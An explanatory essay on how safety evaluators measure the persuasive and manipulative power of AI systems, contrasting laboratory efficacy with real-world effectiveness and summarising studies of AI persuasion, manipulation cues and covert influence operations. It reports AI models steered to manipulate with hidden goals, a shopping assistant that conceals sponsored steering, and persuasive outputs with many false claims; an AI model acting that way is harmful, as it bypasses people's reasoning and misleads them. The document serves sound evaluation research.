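# Efficacy and Effectiveness in Safety Evaluations of Deployed Persuasive AI

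## What persuasive AI is and what a trial of it can measure

A persuasive model is an AI system that changes what its users believe or do, through conversation or messages, whether by design, by misuse or as a side effect. To measure how strongly such a system influences people, researchers usually run an experiment in which they pay volunteers to talk to it, then compare their views with those of volunteers who did something else. This measures efficacy, the system's effect under controlled conditions on people who actually receive it. A developer or regulator considering a public release needs to know the system's effectiveness, which is its effect in ordinary use on the people who are offered it. Those people may leave after one line or start a conversation just to argue. Medical researchers have distinguished efficacy from effectiveness for more than half a century, and people who evaluate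 AI have begun to borrow their methods.

### Three kinds of persuasive model

Some AI systems are built to change people's minds. A university team might build a chatbot that talks people out of a conspiracy theory, or a health agency might build one that answers worries about vaccines. A safety evaluator wants to know whether such a system works as promised and whether it ever shifts people's beliefs in the wrong direction.

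General assistants influence people without anyone planning it. A user who asks about a pension reform gets a summary that reflects a choice about which facts matter, and may come away with an opinion he did not have before. The effect may be small in any one conversation, but it can add up across the many conversations a popular assistant has.

An operator, whoever runs the system and writes its instructions, can also direct a persuasive system at other people. A campaign can use a chatbot to canvass voters, and a shop can use one to recommend whatever earns it the most. In a mild case, the shopping assistant in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) steers readers towards sponsored titles in a catalogue of real e-books, and one version hides that it is doing so.

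The same model can fill all three roles, because they differ only in who writes the instructions and for what purpose. Evaluators therefore have to specify the role as well as the model.

### The decision that an evaluation serves

A safety evaluation informs decisions about whether to release a system, with what safeguards, and whether to keep it in service. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, a model that has reached a capability level the company considers dangerous goes to outside users only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. One of the listed capabilities, which the company still labels exploratory, is harmful manipulation. A model has this capability if it is skilled enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional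 harm on a severe scale. "Additional" here means relative to a world without generative AI, so the definition already contains a comparison.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and to keep adding safeguards until the risks are acceptable, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office discussed with the code's signatories how information on real-world use could support those assessments. Such information could complement tests done before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

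Changing someone's mind is not in itself harmful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as persuasion that bypasses the person's capacity to reason. It separates process harm, which manipulation does to someone's autonomy even when it fails, from outcome harm, which occurs when manipulation succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. An evaluator can look for process harm in transcripts, but measuring outcome harm requires studying people and having a way to know what they would have believed otherwise.

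Akbulut and colleagues also use the word "efficacy", but they pair it with "propensity", which is how often a model uses manipulative cues. By efficacy they mean a change in people who took part in an experiment, which fits the medical sense of the word. Neither term covers what happens in ordinary use.

### The vocabulary of a trial

A hypothetical chatbot argues against the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. Its makers measure belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

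Random assignment means that chance, such as a coin toss, decides which volunteers use the chatbot and which join the comparison group. The physician Archie Cochrane, whom Blunt quotes in *Random Reflections*, described it as dividing patients "by some method independent of human choice". If the trial is large enough, the two groups will be similar in age, stubbornness and other traits, including those nobody recorded.

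The volunteers not assigned to the persuasive conversation form the control group. They might spend the same ten minutes chatting with the same AI about their pets. Cochrane was scornful of studies that compared treated patients with "those who refused treatment", and a chatbot trial could easily repeat the mistake, because people who decline to discuss the moon landings probably already differed from those who agree to.

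The meaning of a trial's result also depends on what the control group does. In the design of Akbulut and colleagues, control participants read information cards that favour one side, while the others talk to a model that argues for one side. The difference between the groups measures what conversation adds to one-sided written information. A comparison with a control group that read nothing would instead measure the whole effect of talking to the model, which would probably be larger.

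The average treatment effect puts this into symbols. Write Y(1) for a person's score if she talks to the chatbot and Y(0) for her score if she does not. Suppose Ana would end at 40 after the conversation and at 55 without it. Her own effect is Y(1) − Y(0) = −15. No one can ever observe it, because Ana either has the conversation or doesn't. What researchers can estimate is the average over a population:

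ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average. Random assignment makes the chatbot group a fair sample of the Y(1) scores and the control group a fair sample of the Y(0) scores. If the first group averages 52 and the second 60, the estimated effect is −8 points. The average hides how the change is spread. Everyone may have moved by 8, or one person in five by 40 while the rest stayed put, and a safety evaluator would care which.

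Percentage points measure effects on outcomes that either happen or do not. If 30% of the control group would forward a video about the hoax and 24% of the chatbot group would, the effect is a fall of 6 percentage points, or a relative fall of one fifth. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) uses percentage points for the share of people who sign a petition and separate measures for how much they support it.

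A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and researchers divide the change in scores by it to compare results from different scales. If belief scores have a standard deviation of 20, a shift of 8 points is 0.4 standard deviations. In a sample of people who think alike, the standard deviation might be 10, and the same shift would be 0.8 standard deviations. A large effect in standard deviations can therefore come from a sample with similar beliefs as easily as from a very persuasive chatbot.

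Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference between the groups. It fails if, say, the angriest believers leave the moon conversation and nobody leaves the one about pets. External validity concerns whether the effect would hold for other people, settings, versions of the treatment and outcomes. A result from paid Americans in a quiet month, for example, may not hold for members of a conspiracy forum. A trial can be strong in one kind of validity and weak in the other. It can also produce what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls "a credible answer to the wrong question" by measuring the wrong thing.

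The estimand is the quantity a study sets out to estimate, defined by its population, comparison and outcome. For the moon chatbot, it might be the average difference in belief after one month between talking to the chatbot and reading a web page on the same subject, among adults who follow a link to the chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a one-sentence template for claims about such effects, with slots for the population, the kind of AI access, the size and uncertainty of the effect, the outcome, the alternative and the period, and a final clause on where further evidence would be necessary. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond what the study measured.

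### Where efficacy and effectiveness come from

In 1966 Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, observed that some cancer researchers ran trials to learn whether a drug had promise, and others to learn how to treat the next patient. A year later the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch argued more generally that most trials were badly formulated because their designers had not decided which problem they were solving. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, a history of the idea, describes their distinction between explanatory trials, which test a hypothesis about how a treatment works, and pragmatic trials, which help someone choose between treatments.

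Their example was an imaginary comparison of radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of a drug that sensitises the tumour. An explanatory trialist would delay radiotherapy in the comparison group until day 31, so that the drug is the only difference. A pragmatic trialist would start that group's radiotherapy immediately, as doctors would in practice. If the drug makes radiation work better, but not by enough to justify a month's delay, the explanatory trial would favour the drug, the pragmatic trial would favour radiotherapy alone, and both results would be correct.

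The purpose of a trial also guides which patients are chosen. Explanatory trialists often pick the patients who could respond most, and may drop those who take their medicine irregularly during a test period. Pragmatic trialists start with the patients to whom the conclusion should apply and keep those who stop treatment, an early form of what statisticians now call intention-to-treat analysis.

The other source is Cochrane's *Effectiveness and efficiency* (1972), a short book on how a health service should judge treatments. *Can it work?* (Haynes, 1999) credits him with three concepts. Efficacy is whether a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, effectiveness is whether it does so in usual care, and efficiency is what it achieves for the resources it uses. This gives Cochrane slightly too much credit. *Why Only Efficiency, and Not Efficacy, Matters in Psychotherapy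 Practice* (Berg, 2021) points out that he used "effectiveness" for what others called efficacy, simply because he disliked the word "efficacy", and included much of the move into practice under "efficiency". Later writers settled the present usage and linked it to the French pair. A table in *Making trials matter* matches the explanatory attitude with efficacy and the pragmatic attitude with effectiveness.

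An exercise programme may help nearly everyone who completes it but do very little for the patients whose doctors recommend it, if most of them stop going after a fortnight. *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* defines efficacy as the effect on people who receive a treatment and effectiveness as the effect on people who are offered it. It treats the two as ends of a scale, with most trials somewhere in between and some closer to one end in their setting than in their choice of participants.

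A persuasive chatbot is more like a training programme than a pill given in a hospital ward, because it can do nothing for a person who never opens it. It is even more like a talking treatment. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* describes a dispute over whether many trials of one such treatment, short counselling for drinkers, had tested efficacy or effectiveness. For AI, a pragmatic trial is a randomised trial run under the conditions of ordinary use to inform a practical decision.

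Medicine also customarily tests efficacy before effectiveness. The psychologist Brian Flay, whose account *Tempering implementation optimism* summarises, held that researchers should demonstrate the first before they test the second. That order is sensible for a drug, which patients cannot get until the trials are over, but it is less obviously right for a general assistant that the public is already using.

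### How paid participants differ from users

Trials of persuasive models commonly recruit through crowd-working platforms, websites where people do short tasks for money. These participants answered an advertisement, and they may have more practice with AI than most people. Users also select themselves, but in other ways. Someone who seeks out the moon chatbot from curiosity may be easier to persuade than a paid participant, while someone whose sister sent him the link may be harder to persuade.

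Trials and ordinary use also differ in how much attention people give the model. Akbulut and colleagues had participants exchange at least five turns with the model. This design is forced exposure, because people must receive the persuasive message or conversation to take part. Ordinary users can leave whenever they like, and many never encounter the message. This difference could matter more than the quality of the arguments, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that exposure varies far more across digital content than the persuasive force of each exposure does.

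Payment keeps people in the conversation and encourages them to cooperate. Workers who want the fee and future jobs read the messages and are unlikely to insult the software. But they also know that researchers are studying them, so they may report the change of mind they think the researchers want, or be more guarded than a shopper asking about novels.

Prior attitude may be the most awkward of the differences, because researchers often select for it. A person who scores 5 on the moon-hoax scale can hardly score any lower, so a team testing a debunking chatbot will want believers, much as explanatory trialists want patients with room to respond. The public that encounters the chatbot includes people who never held the belief and people who have built friendships around it.

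Conversations in a trial can differ from those outside it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that its persuaders and their audience were strangers, whereas much persuasion by text happens between friends or between doctors and patients. Outside a trial, people may also return to an AI many times, and each conversation may or may not replace another source of influence.

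Participants' attention and payment probably make effects larger in the laboratory than in deployment. But repeated conversations and users who arrive wanting to talk could make effects larger in deployment, so we can't determine a fixed discount for laboratory results by reasoning alone.

### Adversarial users

An adversarial user works against the system's purpose. The mildest kind resists by arguing back, changing the subject, giving the chatbot false answers or continuing only to win the argument. Such users may harm no one, but they reduce the effect of a system that is supposed to help, and paid studies are likely to include few of them.

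Users who subvert the system try to make it do something other than its intended task. They might coax the moon chatbot into writing the best case for the hoax, or look for a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model past its safeguards. How often they succeed matters far more here than the average change in users' beliefs. Google DeepMind accordingly lists refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks among the evidence for judging safeguards.

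The most serious case is a user who has a general assistant write messages to persuade other people, such as forum posts or a hundred letters to frightened pensioners. In effect, he becomes the operator of a persuasive system, running on someone else's software and perhaps against its rules. The people he targets never open the assistant, so a trial that samples its users will miss them, however well the sample is chosen.

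Researchers can agree on all these terms and still disagree about which kind of test should be the main basis for deciding whether to release a system. Some favour controlled experiments, arguing that only tight control over who receives what shows that the system, and nothing else, changed people's minds. Others prefer randomised trials in ordinary use, because a safety decision concerns the people who will encounter the system, including those who ignore it. A third group would keep laboratory experiments and adjust the results statistically for differences between participants and users. A fourth would start with hostile users, since the worst harm may come from a few people whose behaviour an average would not reflect.

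## The case for controlled experiments

If a chatbot changes nobody's mind in ordinary use, its arguments may be weak, or hardly anyone may have read them. Researchers who only observe ordinary use can struggle to tell which. In a randomised experiment, everyone in the treatment group has the conversation, so a difference in belief at the end reflects what the system can do. Supporters of this approach want evaluators to measure efficacy first and leave uptake, the share of people offered a system who use it, until they have found an effect worth worrying about.

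Controlled experiments can also need far fewer participants than field trials. Suppose that a conversation moves people by 10 points and that 5% of those offered it take part. If the offer has no effect on the rest, the average effect over everyone offered the conversation is 0.5 points. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect 20 times smaller takes about 400 times as many people, or 400,000 in a field trial instead of 1,000 in an experiment.

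Exposure can change after release even if the model does not. An operator might move a chatbot from an obscure web page into a messaging app that people open every hour, and reassuring results from a pilot on the web page would then be of very little use. A team that has measured efficacy at least knows how persuasive the model could be if people paid attention to it. Fire-safety laboratories similarly test how a sofa responds to a flame without first finding out how many of its buyers smoke.

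### Finding out what does the persuading

In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a statement, talk to a model instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. Costello, Pennycook and Rand used such conversations in 2024 to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and much of the later work builds on theirs.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) applied the design to 76,977 UK adults, recruited through the crowd-working platform Prolific, in three experiments covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations in the treatment group averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and still receive their full fee.

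Random assignment extended to the model, its training and its instructions, so the researchers could estimate what each contributed:

- A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message that the same model had written.
- Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which differed only in the later stages of their training, were 3.5 points apart.
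- Tailoring the arguments to the participant added only 0.4 points.
- An instruction to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the bare instruction.

Training can make a small model as persuasive as a large one, so controlling only the largest models may not control persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding that of an early version of GPT-4o.

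They also checked 466,769 factual claims, using an AI system whose ratings they had compared with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were accurate overall. For the later version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, and 78% were accurate under the other instructions. Making false claims did not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect reached 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

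Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, at rates that differed somewhat between conditions. The main results held when the researchers assumed that none of the dropouts had changed their minds. This is explanatory work in Schwartz and Lellouch's sense. It would be very hard to do in ordinary use, where people choose their own assistant and nobody varies its instructions at random.

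### Comparing AI with people

A shift of 10 points is hard to judge without a comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides human benchmarks from four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Software randomly assigned each of these people on arrival to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a chat with GPT-4o about a neutral subject. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. In the first three experiments, the conversations concerned ten British policy proposals and lasted a median of 14 minutes.

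| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
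| 43 of those debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gap between the debaters and the AI, measured within each experiment, narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

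In the first experiment, the AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The volume of information therefore looks like the main source of the AI's advantage, which fits the earlier finding about facts and evidence. Limiting message length might then protect users better than limiting personal data, though an operator who profits from persuasion would have little reason to do it.

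The contest was slightly unfair to the humans. To keep AI-written text out, the software disabled pasting, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour, which matters because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

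Much of the effect on attitudes later faded. In September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The AI's small lasting effect on attitudes suggests that participants weren't just being polite to the researchers, since few people would continue to do that ten months later.

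A campaign manager would probably compare a chatbot with an advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made this comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, 12,988 people talked to one of four chatbots, watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate, or saw something unrelated to politics. The chatbots raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the video raised it by 13.5.

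The experiment also covered the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced that video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used an estimate of the advertisement's effect from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples, which gave 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. That comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Even the immigration result compares a seven-turn conversation with at most a minute of video, so it is much better evidence of what each format can achieve once people are paying attention than of what a campaign would get for its money.

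### Comparing models

Someone choosing between two models needs to know whether one is more persuasive. Records of ordinary use can't reliably show this, because each model attracts different users. If Grok users changed their minds less often than Claude users, the reason could be the model or the users. Randomly assigning people to models removes the difference in users.

In their second experiment, in November 2025, Chen and colleagues assigned 6,157 people to one of four models or to a control group. Each model argued against the participant's existing view on immigration or the minimum wage. Averaged over issues and instructions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 percentage points, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. The standard errors (the likely size of chance error) ran from 2.9 to 5.1 points because effects varied a lot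 between issues and positions. On the minimum wage alone, the models ranked in the same order with standard errors of about 1.4 points, so the ranking isn't just noise.

A model's measured efficacy depends on its instructions. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which was to argue with information, and found no overall benefit. Compared with a plain instruction to persuade, it raised Claude's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 ranked first under the plain instruction. A safety team that had tested GPT-5 only with the supposedly optimal prompt would have understated its efficacy by almost half.

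This variation between prompts makes it hard to give each model a single persuasiveness score, but it also counts in favour of laboratory work, where testing another prompt takes only a few hundred more participants. An operator who wants to mislead people can try many prompts, so an evaluator should try several before the operator does.

### Testing before release

Developers can run a controlled experiment before a model has users. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model's manipulative efficacy was higher than that of a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly higher than that of earlier models. It also stayed below the company's alert threshold, which is meant to warn that a dangerous capability may be near. Based on these findings and results on other risks, the company judged the model acceptable for release.

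Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a real policy question, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third turned over flip cards with arguments or reviews favouring one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. Under explicit steering, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the goal but no specific techniques, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

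The results are odds ratios, where 1 would mean no difference from the flip-card group. In the finance experiments, 316 people under explicit steering (49%) strengthened their belief, meaning they moved at least halfway from their starting position towards the extreme they already leaned to. The other 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. In the flip-card group, 99 people (17%) strengthened their belief and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76.

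| Outcome (explicit / non-explicit steering) | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Agreed to sign a petition or consult an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

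The effects on belief are much clearer than those on action. The 95% intervals include 1 for both actions in health, for seeking advice in finance, and for donating money in public policy.

In health, the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on medical topics made it dull to talk to, and participants did rate it as repetitive and unhelpful. The cards may also be part of the reason, since the health cards looked like reviews from other users and changed more minds than the cards in the other two subjects. A ratio below 1 here means that the model persuaded less than favourable reviews did, but it could still have persuaded quite a few people.

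An AI judge looked for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These figures are rough, because the judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. Yet policy outcomes did not differ significantly between the two kinds of steering, and appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion. An evaluator who only counted cues in transcripts would have misjudged how well the model persuaded, which is a good reason to make the effort to recruit human participants.

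Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. For example, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves or their money on policy and health, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often. These tests pool the experimental conditions, so they show that people in different countries changed their minds or acted at different rates, but not whether the model's advantage over the cards also differed by country.

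Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge limits to external validity. They describe an online study as "necessarily removed from real-world settings", since it can offer participants incentives but cannot ethically cause them real harm. They warn that results from one subject or region may not hold in another. They did not test influence on groups, the use of a model to write material for influence campaigns, speech or video, highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, or settings such as companionship and romance. Several of these are among people's main worries about manipulation, so a result below the alert threshold supports a narrower conclusion than "this model is not dangerously manipulative".

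### When a laboratory effect is an upper bound

Supporters of controlled experiments often treat a laboratory effect as an upper limit on a model's effect after release, because the public will pay less attention than paid participants do. If it were always an upper limit, a small laboratory effect would be strong evidence that a model is safe to release.

Suppose that a share u of the people offered a system use it, that their beliefs shift by m points on average, and that the offer does nothing to anyone else. Then

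effect in ordinary use = u × m

Since u cannot exceed 1, this can be larger than the laboratory effect only if m is also larger than that effect. The claim therefore depends on whether people who use the system move further than the participants did. They won't if three conditions hold: the system and its instructions are the same, users get no more exposure than participants did (and extra exposure never reduces persuasion), and users are on average no easier to persuade than participants were.

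A campaign that texts voters a link to a chatbot may well meet all three. Most recipients will ignore the link, and many of the others will leave after a message or two. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will sustain demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* makes a similar point about its own 14-minute conversations. Participants stayed for seven turns when two would have earned the fee, which suggests that money was not their only reason for staying. But they had already set the time aside, unlike someone who reads a campaign's text message at a bus stop.

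The condition about instructions is easy to violate. GPT-5's effect nearly doubled when Chen and colleagues changed the prompt, so the effect measured with the weaker prompt was not an upper limit on what an operator could achieve. Comparing a model against one-sided flip cards can also understate its effect on a user who would otherwise have read nothing.

Long use can break the bound even when each conversation is weaker than the one in the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. With steady fading, about 80% would survive each week. Imagine a distracted user who moves only 4 points per conversation, where a laboratory participant moved 10, but who returns to the subject every week. The accumulated shift approaches

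4 + 4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.8² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 points

This total is twice the laboratory effect. It is too high, because it assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, even though by then the user has heard most of the arguments and has less room to change their view. If every conversation were half as strong, the total would still reach 10. Nobody knows the real figure, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

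Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that one-off experiments would understate persuasion if people come to trust an assistant they use often, and overstate it if people learn to spot an unreliable one. In their experiments, participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser and then revised their answers. In some conditions the AI adviser always argued for the right answer, and in others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the adviser that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

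Trust in these experiments started high, did not grow, and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This counts against the idea that familiarity makes people steadily easier to persuade, at least over five short conversations about logic and physics. It also counts against the hope that experience protects users, since someone who takes an assistant's advice on a pension reform may never find out whether it was right. Months of companionship with a chatbot could have different effects. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults over four waves, is a step towards studying longer use.

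The condition about people fails when those most at risk never join a panel. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were adults fluent in English who had signed up for paid studies and passed a short writing test. Such a sample excludes teenagers who talk to a chatbot all night, and probably people in a mental health crisis. If 98% of users move by 3 points and 2% move by 40, the average is 3.7, which is below a laboratory effect of 10. The laboratory effect is then still an upper bound for the population as a whole, but one user in 50 moves four times that far. Recruiting a larger panel would not reveal these users if they never enrol.

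## The case for trials in ordinary use

A trial inside the product could reach many of the people whom a paid panel misses, because nobody has to enrol. The developer randomly gives some accounts the new chatbot, leaves the rest unchanged, and compares everyone in the two groups some weeks later, including people who never open the chatbot. Supporters of such pragmatic trials think the results should carry the most weight in release decisions.

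Their main reason is that a trial in ordinary use makes the comparison a regulator needs, between how the public would fare if a chatbot were released and if it were held back. Laboratory results can be badly misleading about this. Suppose two chatbots both push a risky investment. The first moves the people who talk to it by 12 points, but only 1% of those offered it start a conversation. The second moves people by 3 points, and 30% start one. Averaged over everyone offered them, the first has an effect of 0.12 points and the second 0.9. A safety team with only the laboratory figures would worry more about the first chatbot, although the second shifts opinion more than seven times as much overall.

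The team could in principle estimate effectiveness without a trial by multiplying efficacy by uptake, but only if it had both numbers for real users. These users choose when to start, come back on other days, and might otherwise have asked a brother or read a newspaper. A trial in the product includes the effects of all these behaviors, so the team doesn't have to list them.

Sample size is less of an obstacle for large developers than for other organizations. A field trial might need 400,000 participants, which a university paying them by the hour could not afford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* puts the number of people who talk to general-purpose chatbots each week in the hundreds of millions, so a large developer would need only a fraction of 1% of its users. A health agency with a small website would not have enough users.

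### Getting people to listen

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls this the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

His earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, gives more of the reasoning. People distrust political messages in general, and they avoid or explain away information they dislike. Simon expects them to treat chatbots much as they treat politicians and newspapers they distrust. He also questions whether people would engage in the same way without pay. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations could reduce trust in all of them. It would be hard to detect that in a trial that compares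 two groups of accounts, since the people in both groups live in the same society.

Scarce attention makes persuasion more expensive, but campaigns may still have good reason to pay for chatbots. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

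Ben Tappin, a psychologist at the London School of Economics (LSE) and a co-author of the experiments, raises similar doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues, including Tappin, call voluntary engagement a "critical bottleneck". In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, he and his co-authors add that platforms can block automated accounts by checking who is behind them, so a persuasive model may never reach its targets. They are less hopeful that people will dismiss arguments they know to be AI-written, since labelling messages as AI-written has not made them less persuasive.

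In LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), Tappin says that policymakers and the public should be "clear-eyed about both its potential and its limitations". He is not arguing against laboratory work, and his advice is compatible with measuring efficacy first, as long as someone then measures how much attention people give a chatbot when they aren't being paid.

### The 2026 midterms and covert influence operations

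In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because volunteers give the AI their attention, trust it by default and let it write long paragraphs. He also thinks their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This last point is hard to check. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, which could mean that the AI was very persuasive or that they had never cared much about the policy.

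Tadepalli limits his claim to direct political messages and social media, leaving aside cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. His main evidence is the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and acknowledged that these were not very effective. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, but few voters replied. He argues that if AI messages had been changing minds, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans, who sent most of them, and the polls would have partly missed it. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

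This election had no control group, so the four-point miss combines the error the polls would have made anyway with any effect the advertisements had at the end. The result fits equally well whether the advertisements did nothing and the polls were off by four points for other reasons, or the advertisements gained Republicans one point and the polls were off by five for other reasons.

Timing weakens the inference further, because the effect of an advertisement that changed minds in August would already have shown up in the October polls. Republicans may also have spent more because they were losing, much as doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. And watching a video made with AI is a different treatment from talking with an AI, so even if the videos failed, we would learn little about whether conversations persuade people. A party could have tested the advertisements by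 showing them in a randomly chosen half of its districts and comparing the votes with those in the other half.

Tadepalli's other main evidence comes from reports OpenAI has published since 2024 on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project uncovered hundreds of fake accounts arguing for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts they changed anyone's mind.

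Low engagement is better evidence than an election result, because a post that nobody sees cannot persuade anybody. But people read many posts without liking or answering them, and reply counts don't measure belief. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may be the clumsier ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that covert operations now hold two-way text conversations with the public, and those conversations would leave few public traces even if they worked. OpenAI's first report also predates the models that beat the debaters.

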